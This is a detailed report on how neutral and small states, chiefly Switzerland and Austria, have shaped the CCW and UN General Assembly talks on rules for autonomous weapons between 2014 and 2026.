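# How neutral and small states shape international rules on military AI

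## What neutral and small states are, and where weapons rules are made

Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Since 2014 governments have discussed whether to prohibit some of these weapons, restrict others, or leave them all to the existing law of war. Most of these talks have taken place in Geneva, among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. Since 2023 the UN General Assembly in New York has also dealt with the subject.

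States with little military power have done much of the diplomatic work on rules for military AI. Austria has sponsored resolutions, Costa Rica has hosted a regional conference, a Dutch diplomat chaired the group that drafted the text now under discussion, and a Swiss ambassador presided over the conference that decided in November 2026 what to do with it. None of the four countries could prevent a large military power from building an autonomous weapon. Any influence they have comes through the rules, and the institutions that make the rules differ greatly in how much say they give small states.

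### Neutral, unarmed and small

Permanent neutrality is a legal status that commits a state to staying out of other states' wars and of military alliances. Switzerland is the model. The Swiss government's *Switzerland's policy of neutrality* describes the country's neutrality as "permanent and armed" and says the great powers recognised it in 1815, after Napoleon's defeat. The Hague Conventions of 1907 codified the duties of neutral states. According to the Swiss foreign ministry's page *Neutrality* (FDFA, 2026), a neutral state takes no part in wars, gives the warring parties no military support, keeps its territory closed to them, and treats them equally in regard to private arms exports. In return, its territory is inviolable. These duties apply only to wars between states, and not to operations authorised by the UN Security Council.

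Neutrality is only loosely linked to promoting arms control, which nothing on that list requires. The foreign ministry distinguishes the law of neutrality from the *policy* of neutrality, which covers whatever a neutral state chooses to do to make its status credible. It also credits neutrality with helping Switzerland to offer its "good offices" as a go-between. Swiss politicians and voters still debate how strict the policy should be. On 27 September 2026, about 70 per cent of voters rejected an initiative that would have limited security cooperation with other countries and barred most sanctions not adopted by the UN.

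Austria took on the same status in 1955. Austria-Forum's *Neutralität* recounts that an Austrian delegation undertook in the Moscow Memorandum that April to practise neutrality in the Swiss manner. The constitutional law of 26 October 1955, reproduced in ICL's *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955), permanently rules out military alliances and foreign bases. But Zecha (2015), in *Austrian Security Policy Documents*, points out that Austria departed from the Swiss approach almost at once by joining the UN that same year. Switzerland did not join until 2002. Two countries with nearly the same legal commitment can evidently interpret it differently when deciding how active to be abroad.

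Having no army is different from being neutral. Iceland has no standing army but belongs to NATO, while Switzerland is neutral and well armed. José Figueres Ferrer abolished Costa Rica's armed forces on 1 December 1948, after coming to power through a civil war, and the 1949 constitution confirmed the decision, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica celebrates 72 years without an army* (2020). Article 12 bans the army "as a permanent institution", according to Constitute's *Costa Rica 1949 (rev. 2011)* (1949).

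Smallness is the vaguest of the three, since no treaty defines it. Costa Rica has five million people and the Netherlands has eighteen million, so military weight is a better measure than population for weapons rules. A state is small in this sense if its own forces' compliance would have little effect on whether a rule succeeded. The Netherlands is neither neutral nor unarmed, and it is a founding member of NATO. It is included here because it is modest in size beside the main military powers and because it chaired the Geneva drafting work from 2024.

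### The weapons and the dispute over existing law

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon on the market since the 1990s, shows what "without further human intervention" means. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect to find enemy air defences. It circles there for hours, and when its sensor picks up a radar signal of the right type, it dives into the transmitter and explodes. People choose the area, the launch time and the class of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar or checks what is next to it. With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, an operator watches video and decides on each strike.

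International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in war, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and not to attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Suppose a weapon is launched to search for targets, and an hour later a radar truck parks beside a clinic. One view is that no new rule is needed, because existing law required the commander to consider that possibility beforehand and made the launch unlawful if the risk was too great. The other view is that proportionality has to be judged for a particular attack in particular circumstances, which assumes a person who knows them. Existing law sets no figure for how long or how widely a weapon may search before the commander's judgement no longer holds.

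States agree on more than this dispute suggests. In November 2019 the CCW parties endorsed guiding principles, which Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* summarises. Under these principles, IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, and humans remain responsible for decisions on their use because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles do not settle whether states should take further action. By then, states had proposed four options: a treaty, a political declaration, further discussion, or no further legal measures.

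Those positions have hardly changed at the extremes. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that at the November 2026 conference Russia argued that IHL already governs autonomous technologies and the United States favoured voluntary norms, while most participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The disagreement is partly about law and partly about freedom of action, since a government that expects to field such weapons has reasons to prefer general duties, which it interprets for itself, over specific limits.

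Most proposals for new rules take a two-tier approach: prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has recommended one version since 2021. It would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. It would limit all others, for instance in what kinds of target they may attack and where and for how long they may operate. The Harpy would probably remain lawful, with a cap on how far and how long it could roam. The approach appeals to states in the middle because it does not require them to condemn autonomy as such. It also shifts the argument to which weapons belong in the first tier. Banning only weapons that can never comply with IHL would add little to present law, while banning those that target people would add a lot.

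### The CCW: one objection is enough

The CCW is a framework whose actual prohibitions are in five attached protocols. The Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Disarmament and non-proliferation* lists their subjects as weapons that injure by fragments invisible to X-rays; mines and booby traps; incendiary weapons; blinding lasers; and explosive remnants of war. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that this structure makes it possible to add new protocols without reopening the old ones. A rule on autonomous weapons made in this forum would most naturally be a sixth protocol.

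It would come about in steps:

1. The parties meet, annually or at a Review Conference (normally every five years), and agree a mandate, which is an instruction telling some body what to produce and by when.
2. That body does the work. For autonomous weapons it is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Despite its name it is open to every party, and states outside the convention, international organisations and NGOs may also attend.
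3. The GGE reports to the parties, who decide whether to start negotiations on an instrument.
4. If negotiations succeed, the parties adopt a protocol, and each state then decides for itself whether to be bound by it.

Under the consensus rule, a decision at each of the first three steps, and again at adoption, passes only if no party objects. Unlike unanimity, this does not require every state to approve. Much of Geneva diplomacy therefore consists of finding wording that reluctant governments will not object to. For example, the GGE's 2023 mandate was to produce elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states that wanted a treaty and states that did not could work on the same text.

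The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' list *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* showed 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in March 2025, but only 111 to its protocol on blinding lasers and 99 to the one on explosive remnants. All four of the small states discussed here are parties to the convention, as are most of the leading military powers, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Sixty-seven UN members, about a third of the total, are not, among them Iran, North Korea, Indonesia, Egypt and many small states in Africa, Asia and the Pacific.

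### The General Assembly: a majority is enough, but the result does not bind

Each of the UN's 193 members has a vote in the General Assembly. A state with a proposal on weapons takes it to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, and looks for co-sponsors. The committee votes on the proposal, then the full Assembly does, usually with the same result. A majority is enough to pass it. The resulting resolution is a recommendation, so a state that voted against it has no legal duty to comply.

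Suppose a small state proposes that governments begin negotiating a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In the CCW, 127 parties accept the proposal or stay silent and one objects. A single objection prevents the chair from declaring consensus, so the proposal fails. The sponsor can weaken the wording until the objector accepts it, or try again the next year. The state then takes the same proposal to the First Committee, where 120 states vote in favour, one votes against and the rest abstain or stay away. The proposal passes, but the state that voted against it can keep developing the weapons and does not have to attend the negotiations.

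JURIST cites a count by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigning organisations, of 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to it. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts the number in favour at nearly 100. These states would very likely have won a vote, but the November 2026 conference adopted no mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia, among others, were opposed.

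The CCW does have an advantage over the Assembly for weak states, because a text it adopts has at least the acquiescence of the governments most able to build the weapon. An Assembly resolution passed over their objections lacks that. But the Assembly can also call a conference by majority vote to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the arms trade and for nuclear weapons.

### How a state without power promotes a rule

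The standard account of how new international rules spread comes from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. Their 1998 paper, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, defines a norm as a shared standard of appropriate behaviour and describes its life cycle in three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs" raise an issue, name it and try to persuade governments. Once a critical mass of states has adopted the norm, a "cascade" begins, in which more states follow because of pressure to conform, a wish for legitimacy and their leaders' concern for how others regard them. In the last stage, states internalise the norm and stop arguing about it. Many norms never gain the critical mass of states needed for a cascade.

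The norm entrepreneurs in this account are mostly individuals and private organisations. The classic example is Henry Dunant, the Geneva banker who saw the battlefield of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the ICRC. Governments that are persuaded early and then work on others are "norm leaders". Austria and Costa Rica are better described as norm leaders, although a foreign ministry that drafts proposals and recruits allies does much of what Dunant did. Norm leaders do not have to be powerful. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first states to give women the vote, ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain.

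Two of the theory's claims bear directly on autonomous weapons. First, tipping rarely occurs before about a third of all states have adopted a norm. Landmines reached that point in May 1997, when about 60 states supported a ban, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. Second, some states matter more than others. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm's purpose would suffer without it. France and Britain were critical because both produced landmines, and both came to support the ban in mid-1997. Not every critical state has to agree, and the landmine norm spread without the United States.

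By the first measure, autonomous weapons passed the one-third threshold some time ago. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states, about two-thirds of the world, that have at some point expressed general support for a legally binding instrument. A smaller group of 76, including 70 CCW parties, had backed negotiations based on the Geneva text by September 2026. These figures come from the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty but publishes the statements it relies on. The theory requires states to have accepted a rule, while these figures only show support for negotiating one. Hardly any critical states, meaning the leading developers of these weapons, are in the group of 76. Finnemore and Sikkink also proposed the one-third figure only as a tentative hypothesis.

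A small state can influence others by writing the first draft of a proposal, because other states then have to argue by proposing amendments. States often do this in a core group, a few governments that prepare a proposal together and recruit support for it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formed such a group to lead the push for a binding protocol in November 2026. A small state can also chair the negotiations, which lets it control successive drafts and decide when to test for consensus, but it has to keep its own preferences in the background. It can host a conference, where it sets the agenda and can invite countries outside the CCW. In the First Committee, it can sponsor resolutions, which force governments to record positions they could otherwise leave vague. If a forum stays blocked, it can negotiate a treaty elsewhere with willing states. This removes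 the veto, but the states that used it usually stay out of the new treaty.

### Recognising influence

A country's activity in negotiations is easy to count but is little guide to its influence. By Automated Decision Research's tally, Russia spoke most at the GGE's March 2026 session, followed by Austria, Pakistan, the United States and Brazil. Russia and Austria wanted opposite things, so at most one of them can have been getting its way.

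Other kinds of evidence are more useful for showing a state's influence. One is a phrase from a state's working paper that appears in an agreed text. This is the easiest to trace, although popular phrases often come from more than one source. Another is a change of position. In March 2026, for example, 26 countries said for the first time that they supported negotiations on the basis of the Geneva text. The cause of that change is hard to identify, since campaigners, allies and the news from Ukraine were all influencing the same governments. Winning a mandate is stronger evidence, because a mandate commits other states' time and narrows what they can discuss next, and there is often a good record of who proposed it and who resisted it.

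The last kind is changed conduct, when armies give up a weapon or use it differently. This is the purpose of the rules and the hardest kind to establish. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate the existence of a norm from obedience to it. Their example is the United States, which kept using landmines in Korea but felt it had to explain why. That explanation was itself a sign that the norm existed. Autonomous weapons have no specific treaty rule yet that armies could obey or break, so the evidence so far has to come from wording, positions and mandates.

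### The talks from 2014 to 2026

- **2014–2016.** CCW parties hold three informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In December 2016 they decide to set up the GGE.
- **2017.** The GGE meets for the first time.
- **November 2019.** The parties endorse the guiding principles.
- **December 2021.** The Sixth Review Conference, which UNODA records as meeting under French chairmanship, extends the talks but gives no mandate to negotiate a treaty.
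- **2023.** Costa Rica hosts a Latin American and Caribbean conference in February. In November the CCW parties instruct the GGE to formulate elements of an instrument, and in December the General Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons, on Austria's initiative.
- **2024.** The Dutch chair of the GGE begins to circulate a "rolling text" of those elements and revises it from session to session.
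- **September 2025.** Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, calls the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations.
- **August 2026.** The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly appeal for binding rules.
- **September 2026.** The GGE agrees on the text of elements, a result that Diemer (2026), in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, reports as a first success.
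- **21 November 2026.** The Seventh Review Conference, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding, gives the GGE two more years to draft an instrument and leaves its legal form undecided.

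## Switzerland: from applying existing law to backing prohibitions

Switzerland had changed its position on autonomous weapons by the time its ambassador presided over the November 2026 Review Conference. In 2017 it rejected a ban, and in 2019 it still preferred a political declaration to a treaty. By 2024 it was asking the CCW to prohibit several kinds of autonomous weapon, and in 2026 it said its objective was a legally binding instrument. Its legal reasoning changed much less. Switzerland has consistently judged weapons by whether people can use them in compliance with existing law, and it came to support prohibitions largely by working out which weapons would fail that test.

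### The compliance-based approach

Switzerland brought this argument to the GGE's first meeting in November 2017, in a working paper called *A "compliance-based" approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.9). The other papers from that meeting, listed in the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, include a Belgian one on how to define the weapons and an American one on their characteristics. Governments did not agree on a characterisation until September 2026. The Swiss approach gave them something to discuss in the meantime, because it started with what IHL requires of any weapon and moved on to what follows when a machine does part of the work.

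IHL places its duties on people, so a commander who uses a weapon that selects its own targets must still be able to fulfil those duties, perhaps earlier and by other means. On the Swiss view, whether such a weapon is lawful therefore depends on whether the people responsible can foresee and limit its effects in the place where they mean to use it, rather than on its degree of autonomy alone.

The *Arms Control and Disarmament Strategy 2022–2025* (2022) of the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, states that the human control a weapon needs depends on its targets and surroundings. A weapon that attacks only battle tanks needs less immediate control than one whose targets can change status, since a soldier may surrender and a bridge may lose its military importance. A weapon also needs closer control among civilians than in an area with only military targets. The government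 counts some existing weapons as uncontroversial, including short-range defences that shoot down incoming missiles and artillery munitions whose sensors search an area for a target before firing.

The Federal Council spreads human control over the weapon's whole life cycle, so a person does not have to approve each shot. Engineers can program limits that the software cannot exceed, fit fail-safe mechanisms and install recorders so that investigators can trace what happened. The army then tests the weapon and trains its operators. In an attack, a person has to understand the situation, set the parameters of the mission and decide to launch, and should be able to intervene afterwards for as long as is possible and appropriate.

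Testing is important in this scheme because a commander cannot foresee a weapon's effects unless someone has established how it behaves. The Federal Council wants safety precautions to reflect the complexity of the weapon and its surroundings. It also wants them to reflect the supervisor's workload and mental capacity, since an operator who nominally supervises twenty weapons may not be controlling any of them.

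### Reviewing weapons before they enter service

The compliance-based approach relies heavily on an existing procedure, the legal review of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The protocol does not specify how to do this, as the Swiss government noted in a report on IHL reproduced in the ICRC's casebook, so each state sets up its own procedure. In Switzerland, according to the Federal Council, the army may not develop or buy a weapon until the reviewing authority has explicitly confirmed that it complies.

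Switzerland and the Netherlands submitted a second paper to the 2017 meeting, *Weapons Review Mechanisms* (WP.5). The Netherlands told the GGE in 2019 that the paper described the review process in depth and noted the difficulties of carrying it out. Autonomy adds to those difficulties. A reviewer can measure the blast and accuracy of an ordinary shell, but for an autonomous weapon must also judge how software will classify objects in places where it hasn't been tested, and a later update may invalidate that judgment.

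Few governments have explained how they review weapons. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) uses questionnaire answers to describe the procedures of nine countries: the United States, New Zealand and seven European states, including Switzerland and the Netherlands. It does not cover the conclusions these countries reached.

Article 36 (2016), a British organisation named after the provision, identified the main weakness of relying on reviews, which is that states have no duty to show them to anyone and no international body oversees them. Two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon without either learning of the other's. The organisation's *Evaluating ‘meaningful human control’ in weapon review processes* argued that reviews could help to enforce a rule on human control, but that states first had to agree on the rule in new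 international law. In 2019 the Netherlands took up part of this criticism by asking for more openness about the outcomes of reviews. Switzerland has since acknowledged that reviews cannot deal with every problem that autonomous weapons raise.

### From scepticism to a list of prohibitions

In 2017 the Federal Council rejected calls for an international ban. Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, reports that the government had "reservations" and first wanted to clarify which kinds of autonomy were desirable, acceptable and unacceptable. In 2018, when 22 countries supported a pre-emptive ban, Switzerland remained sceptical of one "at this stage", according to Swissinfo, but supported practical measures, and regulation if necessary, to stop any use that would break international law. In March 2019 it told the CCW that a political declaration was "the most promising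 way forward".

This put Switzerland behind many other governments. *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017), a report from the GGE's first meeting, found that most states already regarded a legally binding instrument as the best option. The Swiss foreign-policy think tank foraus also criticised the government's position. It accepted that autonomy might sometimes have humanitarian benefits, but argued that the consequences of a malfunction clearly outweighed them.

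The government began to take a firmer position in 2020, stating that an autonomous weapon would be unlawful if users could not reasonably predict its outcomes, limit its effects as IHL requires, or otherwise use it lawfully. In January 2021 the security policy committee of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, asked the government to examine a doctrine for autonomous weapons and ways of promoting ethical standards abroad. The full chamber adopted the request that June. In December Switzerland delivered a joint statement at the Sixth Review Conference.

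The Federal Council answered parliament in its arms control strategy of February 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into two categories. Switzerland wanted international rules to prevent "fully autonomous" weapons, which are designed for, or capable of, operating outside effective human control. It wanted to regulate "partially autonomous" weapons, which also select and attack targets after activation, but within a framework of sufficient human control. The government suggested a new CCW protocol as one possible form for the rules, but left room for non-binding principles.

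A month later, on 11 March 2022, Switzerland (2022) introduced a joint submission to the GGE on behalf of 23 states. Its partners were nine Latin American states (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Panama, Peru and Uruguay), six European states (Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg and Malta), and Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Kazakhstan, Sri Lanka, the Philippines, the State of Palestine and New Zealand. None of these states is a leading military power. Six of them later joined Brazil in the core group that pressed for a binding protocol in November 2026, so the alliance behind that campaign had largely formed by 2022.

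The 23 states described autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL as "de facto already prohibited". They also committed to work towards prohibiting weapons that are not predictable or controllable enough to meet legal requirements, and towards limits on other autonomous weapons. These limits would cover types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and how people supervise and deactivate the weapon. The states treated voluntary measures, such as sharing good practice, as a complement to international rules, not a replacement. Three years earlier, Switzerland had considered a political declaration the most promising option.

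Even if such weapons are already unlawful, an explicit prohibition could describe the particular weapons that are banned, and other governments could cite that description. The existing duty is general, and each government applies it in private. A prohibition could also cover development and transfer, so a state would have to stop before it had a finished weapon to misuse.

Switzerland was a lead sponsor of the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. In its May 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Switzerland saw "strong value" in the two-tier approach and wanted it at the centre of any instrument. It added human rights law to the tests a weapon has to pass. It was more guarded about the joint call by the Secretary-General and the ICRC president for a binding instrument by 2026. It "takes note" of that call, a phrase diplomats use when they do not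 wish to endorse or oppose something.

The current list is on the foreign ministry's website. In the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Conventional weapons*, Switzerland calls on the CCW to prohibit autonomous weapons

- whose effects people cannot reasonably predict;
- whose impact people cannot limit in accordance with IHL;
- which people cannot otherwise use in accordance with IHL;
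- whose consequences nobody can attribute to a responsible commander.

Swiss diplomats have gone further in negotiations. In *Remarks by the Swiss delegation*, Thöni (2024) asked the GGE in August 2024 to prohibit weapons that operate without appropriate control or human judgement, and those whose effects are not adequately predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable. He also proposed prohibiting systems that can set their own objectives, or change their original program or mission without human validation. These conditions are more specific to autonomy. Whether a weapon can change its own mission is closer to an engineering question than whether it can comply with IHL, which governments could dispute for years.

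The Swiss list does not include a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC has recommended since 2021. The Federal Council has said only that ethical considerations would also affect the degree of control if a system could select and attack people.

### Which Swiss ideas reached the negotiated text

The Dutch chair's draft of 18 December 2025, published as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), allows a detailed comparison. The GGE changed the draft before agreeing on the text of elements nine months later.

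| Swiss proposal | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects or effects that people cannot limit as IHL requires | Prohibits use if effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" |
| Prohibit weapons that people cannot otherwise use lawfully | Prohibits use of weapons "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" |
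| Prohibit weapons whose consequences nobody can attribute to a commander | No such prohibition, but states must ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of command |
| Prohibit systems that set their own objectives or alter their mission | No such prohibition, but states should ensure that a system cannot significantly change mission parameters without human intervention |
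| Limit targets, duration, area and scale | States should restrict all four, as measures to ensure human judgement and control |
| Maintain human control over the life cycle | States should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" across it |
| Strengthen weapon reviews | States should conduct reviews, including of significant modifications; exchange of practices is voluntary |

Most of the Swiss ideas are there, though several had become recommendations. The first two rows match most closely in wording, but they are weak evidence of Swiss influence. Additional Protocol I already defines indiscriminate attacks partly by effects that the attacker cannot limit as the law requires, and anyone drafting from IHL would probably borrow the phrase. The ICRC had also asked for a ban on unpredictable weapons and for limits on target, place and time. The Federal Council itself credits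 the ICRC and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI for its scheme of controls. It is safer to say that Switzerland helped make this legal vocabulary common than that it wrote particular clauses.

In August 2024, Thöni proposed a prohibition on systems that change their own missions. By December 2025, this had been weakened to a recommended measure. After the GGE agreed on its text in September 2026, France listed limits on a system's ability to modify mission parameters among the missing elements, along with legal reviews of modified systems and technical standards for testing, according to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

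Switzerland also lost a provision meant to stop unlawful systems from being created, a goal it had held since 2022. Under the December draft, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they could not use lawfully. On 3 September 2026, the day before agreement, the chair removed the paragraph. According to a UN transcript of the session, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. The main prohibitions left in the draft concerned the use of weapons.

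At that session Switzerland called the revised draft a "possible landing zone" and the minimum basis for moving forward. It warned that further deletions could jeopardize the whole package. Austria later complained of important deletions and last-minute changes by a few delegations, but neither country blocked the result. The following week Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central. It asked for negotiations on a legally binding instrument within the CCW, perhaps combined with politically binding elements.

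### Did the focus on compliance delay a treaty?

Before the GGE existed, campaigners were already objecting to a debate centred on legal compliance. In *Laws for LAWS*, Acheson (2016) discussed an earlier Swiss paper on the relevant branches of law and argued that the legal problems were only part of the matter. On this view, letting a machine decide whom to kill is a moral problem even if the machine makes no legal mistakes. Acheson wanted a prohibition, and a debate about compliance can delay one indefinitely because a government can always answer that better sensors or more testing will solve the problem.

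States opposed to new rules can also accept nearly all of the compliance argument. Russia said in September 2026 that human control was important for ensuring respect for international humanitarian law, and that each state should decide what form that control takes. Turkey accepted the agreed text but said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text's references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards. Both states could use the terms Switzerland had promoted without accepting any further limit on their weapons.

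Switzerland's case for the approach rests on the participation of the major military powers. The foreign ministry stresses that the CCW includes all of them and balances military and humanitarian interests. In its 2024 submission, Switzerland argued that no other forum seemed better placed. A proposal framed as the application of existing law lets those powers take part without first conceding that their weapons are immoral, and in September 2026 they agreed to a text that includes prohibitions.

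Neither side can prove its claim. Under the consensus rule, Swiss support for a ban in 2017 would not have produced a mandate. Critics can fairly say, at most, that Switzerland gave cautious governments a respectable alternative to the treaty camp for several years, which made the objectors look less isolated. Equally, the United States and Russia would probably have stayed in the CCW without Swiss help, because they can block decisions there. Keeping them there was not enough to obtain a treaty mandate in November 2026. The compliance-based approach deserves more credit for the content of the agreed text than for any progress towards making it binding.

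### The army, industry and neutrality

Swiss policy also had to suit the Swiss army. The Federal Council states that the army has "no need for or interest in" weapons outside effective human control and that Switzerland does not intend to buy fully autonomous ones. It does want to use autonomy for defence, particularly against aircraft, missiles and artillery fire that arrive too fast for a human operator to respond to each one. The two-tier approach fits these interests because the first tier covers weapons the army has already ruled out, while the second leaves room for those it may want. The Swiss commitment to prohibitions is therefore credible, but it requires the army to give up little.

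The Swiss army has adopted legality, responsibility, reliability and agility as its own guiding principles. The first three commit it to weapons it has shown to be lawful, human responsibility for the use of force, and effects it can reasonably foresee. Agility means following new technology and exchanging good practice with other armed forces. The principles bind only the army and leave it to judge what is reasonable.

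Industry has given the government another reason for caution. Stephen Herzog of the Center for Security Studies in Zurich told Swissinfo that Switzerland, a leading country in robotics and artificial intelligence, feared a complete ban would affect its exports. The researcher Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan thought this fear only partly justified, because the talks had so far dealt mainly with the use of weapons and not with export controls. She found the worry that a ban would discourage investment in research more convincing. The December 2025 draft later addressed transfers, but only of weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and that was the paragraph the chair removed. Swiss diplomats had asked for rules on development, so commercial interests evidently do not explain the whole position.

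Neutrality gives a state reasons both for and against supporting new limits on weapons, and its legal duties do not settle which should prevail. A neutral country outside any alliance has to be able to defend itself, which favours keeping useful weapons available. A country that offers itself as a mediator also has reason to avoid proposals that many other states will reject. But a small state that relies on law for its protection has an interest in stronger law.

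The recent Swiss dispute over neutrality had little bearing on autonomous weapons. The initiative that voters rejected in September 2026 would not have prevented Switzerland from negotiating a weapons treaty, although its limits on security cooperation might have complicated the army's exchanges with foreign forces. The rejection left the government free to continue as before. Switzerland had already refused to sign the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which Austria, also neutral, did sign, so neutrality itself seems to do little to determine a country's view of a prohibition.

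## Austria: taking autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly

Austria thought that one forum was not enough, so it kept pressing for a treaty in Geneva while gathering support at the General Assembly in New York, where no government has a veto. Switzerland, by contrast, argued in 2024 that no forum seemed better placed than the CCW to deal with autonomous weapons. Seventy states backed a joint statement in 2022, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in 2023, and the First Committee has adopted another every autumn since.

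Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva and an architect of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, gave Austria's reasons for the General Assembly resolutions in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* (Kmentt, 2026). He told a meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue for Asia and the Pacific, that the resolutions "democratize" the discussion. They bring in states outside the CCW and parties that lack the staff to follow the talks in Geneva. Kmentt expects autonomous weapons to be fairly cheap and to spread easily, so countries that will never build one may still have to face them.

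The Assembly can also take up subjects that the GGE mostly leaves aside. Suppose a police force sends an autonomous drone against smugglers at a border. Because there is no armed conflict, human rights law applies instead of IHL, and it permits killing in far fewer circumstances. The GGE works on the law of war, so it has little to offer on such a case. Other subjects Kmentt listed are the risk of unintended escalation between states, the spread of the weapons to armed groups, and international criminal law.

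He also openly wanted to put pressure on the talks in Geneva. A resolution lets most of the world's governments state what they expect from the GGE and when they expect it.

### Austria's own demands

Austria wants more from a treaty than Switzerland does. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria accepted that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons but said it was not developed enough to meet all the challenges they raise. It asked for a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, which is close to the Swiss list. It also wanted to ban weapons that select and attack people in ways that violate human dignity, the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. The last two phrases come from an old clause in the law of war, meant for situations that no treaty covers.

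Austria's wording is narrower than the ICRC's proposed ban on all autonomous weapons that target people. It prohibits only those that do so in a degrading or inhumane manner, and a government could argue that its own weapon does not. Still, the test is partly moral, so better sensors would not necessarily satisfy it. The Swiss list contains nothing similar.

Austria wants "meaningful human control" over all other autonomous weapons. The operator must understand how the weapon works and assess where it will operate, then set the limits this requires on duration, area, types of target and number of attacks. The operator must also be able to judge the foreseeable effects on moral as well as legal grounds. Changes to the system, including to the data its functions are based on, would require a new assessment. States would regularly review how well the treaty was working.

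Austria also wants to drop the word "lethal", because IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death. The Assembly's resolutions still have "lethal" in the title, but most of the 2025 text refers simply to autonomous weapons systems.

These demands have broad support at home. On 17 April 2024 the Austrian parliament adopted an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a binding instrument.

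### The first resolution, 2023

The joint statement of 2022 let Austria gauge support without a vote. It drew 70 supporters, a little over a third of the UN's membership. The following year Austria submitted a draft resolution with Belgium, Brazil, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Switzerland. Of these eleven states, all but Brazil had joined the submission that Switzerland introduced in the GGE in March 2022, so Austria was largely bringing an existing group from the Geneva talks to the General Assembly in New York.

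The draft stressed that the world urgently needed to address concerns about autonomous weapons. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and others and report back in 2024, but it did not require any state to accept a rule or even agree to negotiate one.

On 1 November 2023 the First Committee adopted the draft by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, as Stop Killer Robots reported in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The United States voted in favour. According to Computer Weekly, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against, and China, North Korea, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Egypt, which is not a party to the CCW, told the committee that algorithms must never have full control over decisions to kill or harm people.

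The full Assembly adopted the text on 22 December as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Support had not really fallen since November. Ten fewer states voted, and Niger no longer voted against it.

The resolution also put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the Assembly's next annual session, as Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) noted. An agenda item lets a sponsor return the next year with a stronger text without arguing again about whether the Assembly should discuss the subject.

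### The Vienna conference, April 2024

Austria then called a conference for the months when governments were due to send their views to the Secretary-General. Kmentt, then head of disarmament at the foreign ministry, told Klare (2024), in *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, that experts at the conference would supply material for the Secretary-General's report and that the event would encourage governments to make their own submissions. The conference competed with a meeting the United States had held in March, which brought together about 150 people from countries that endorsed its voluntary declaration on military AI.

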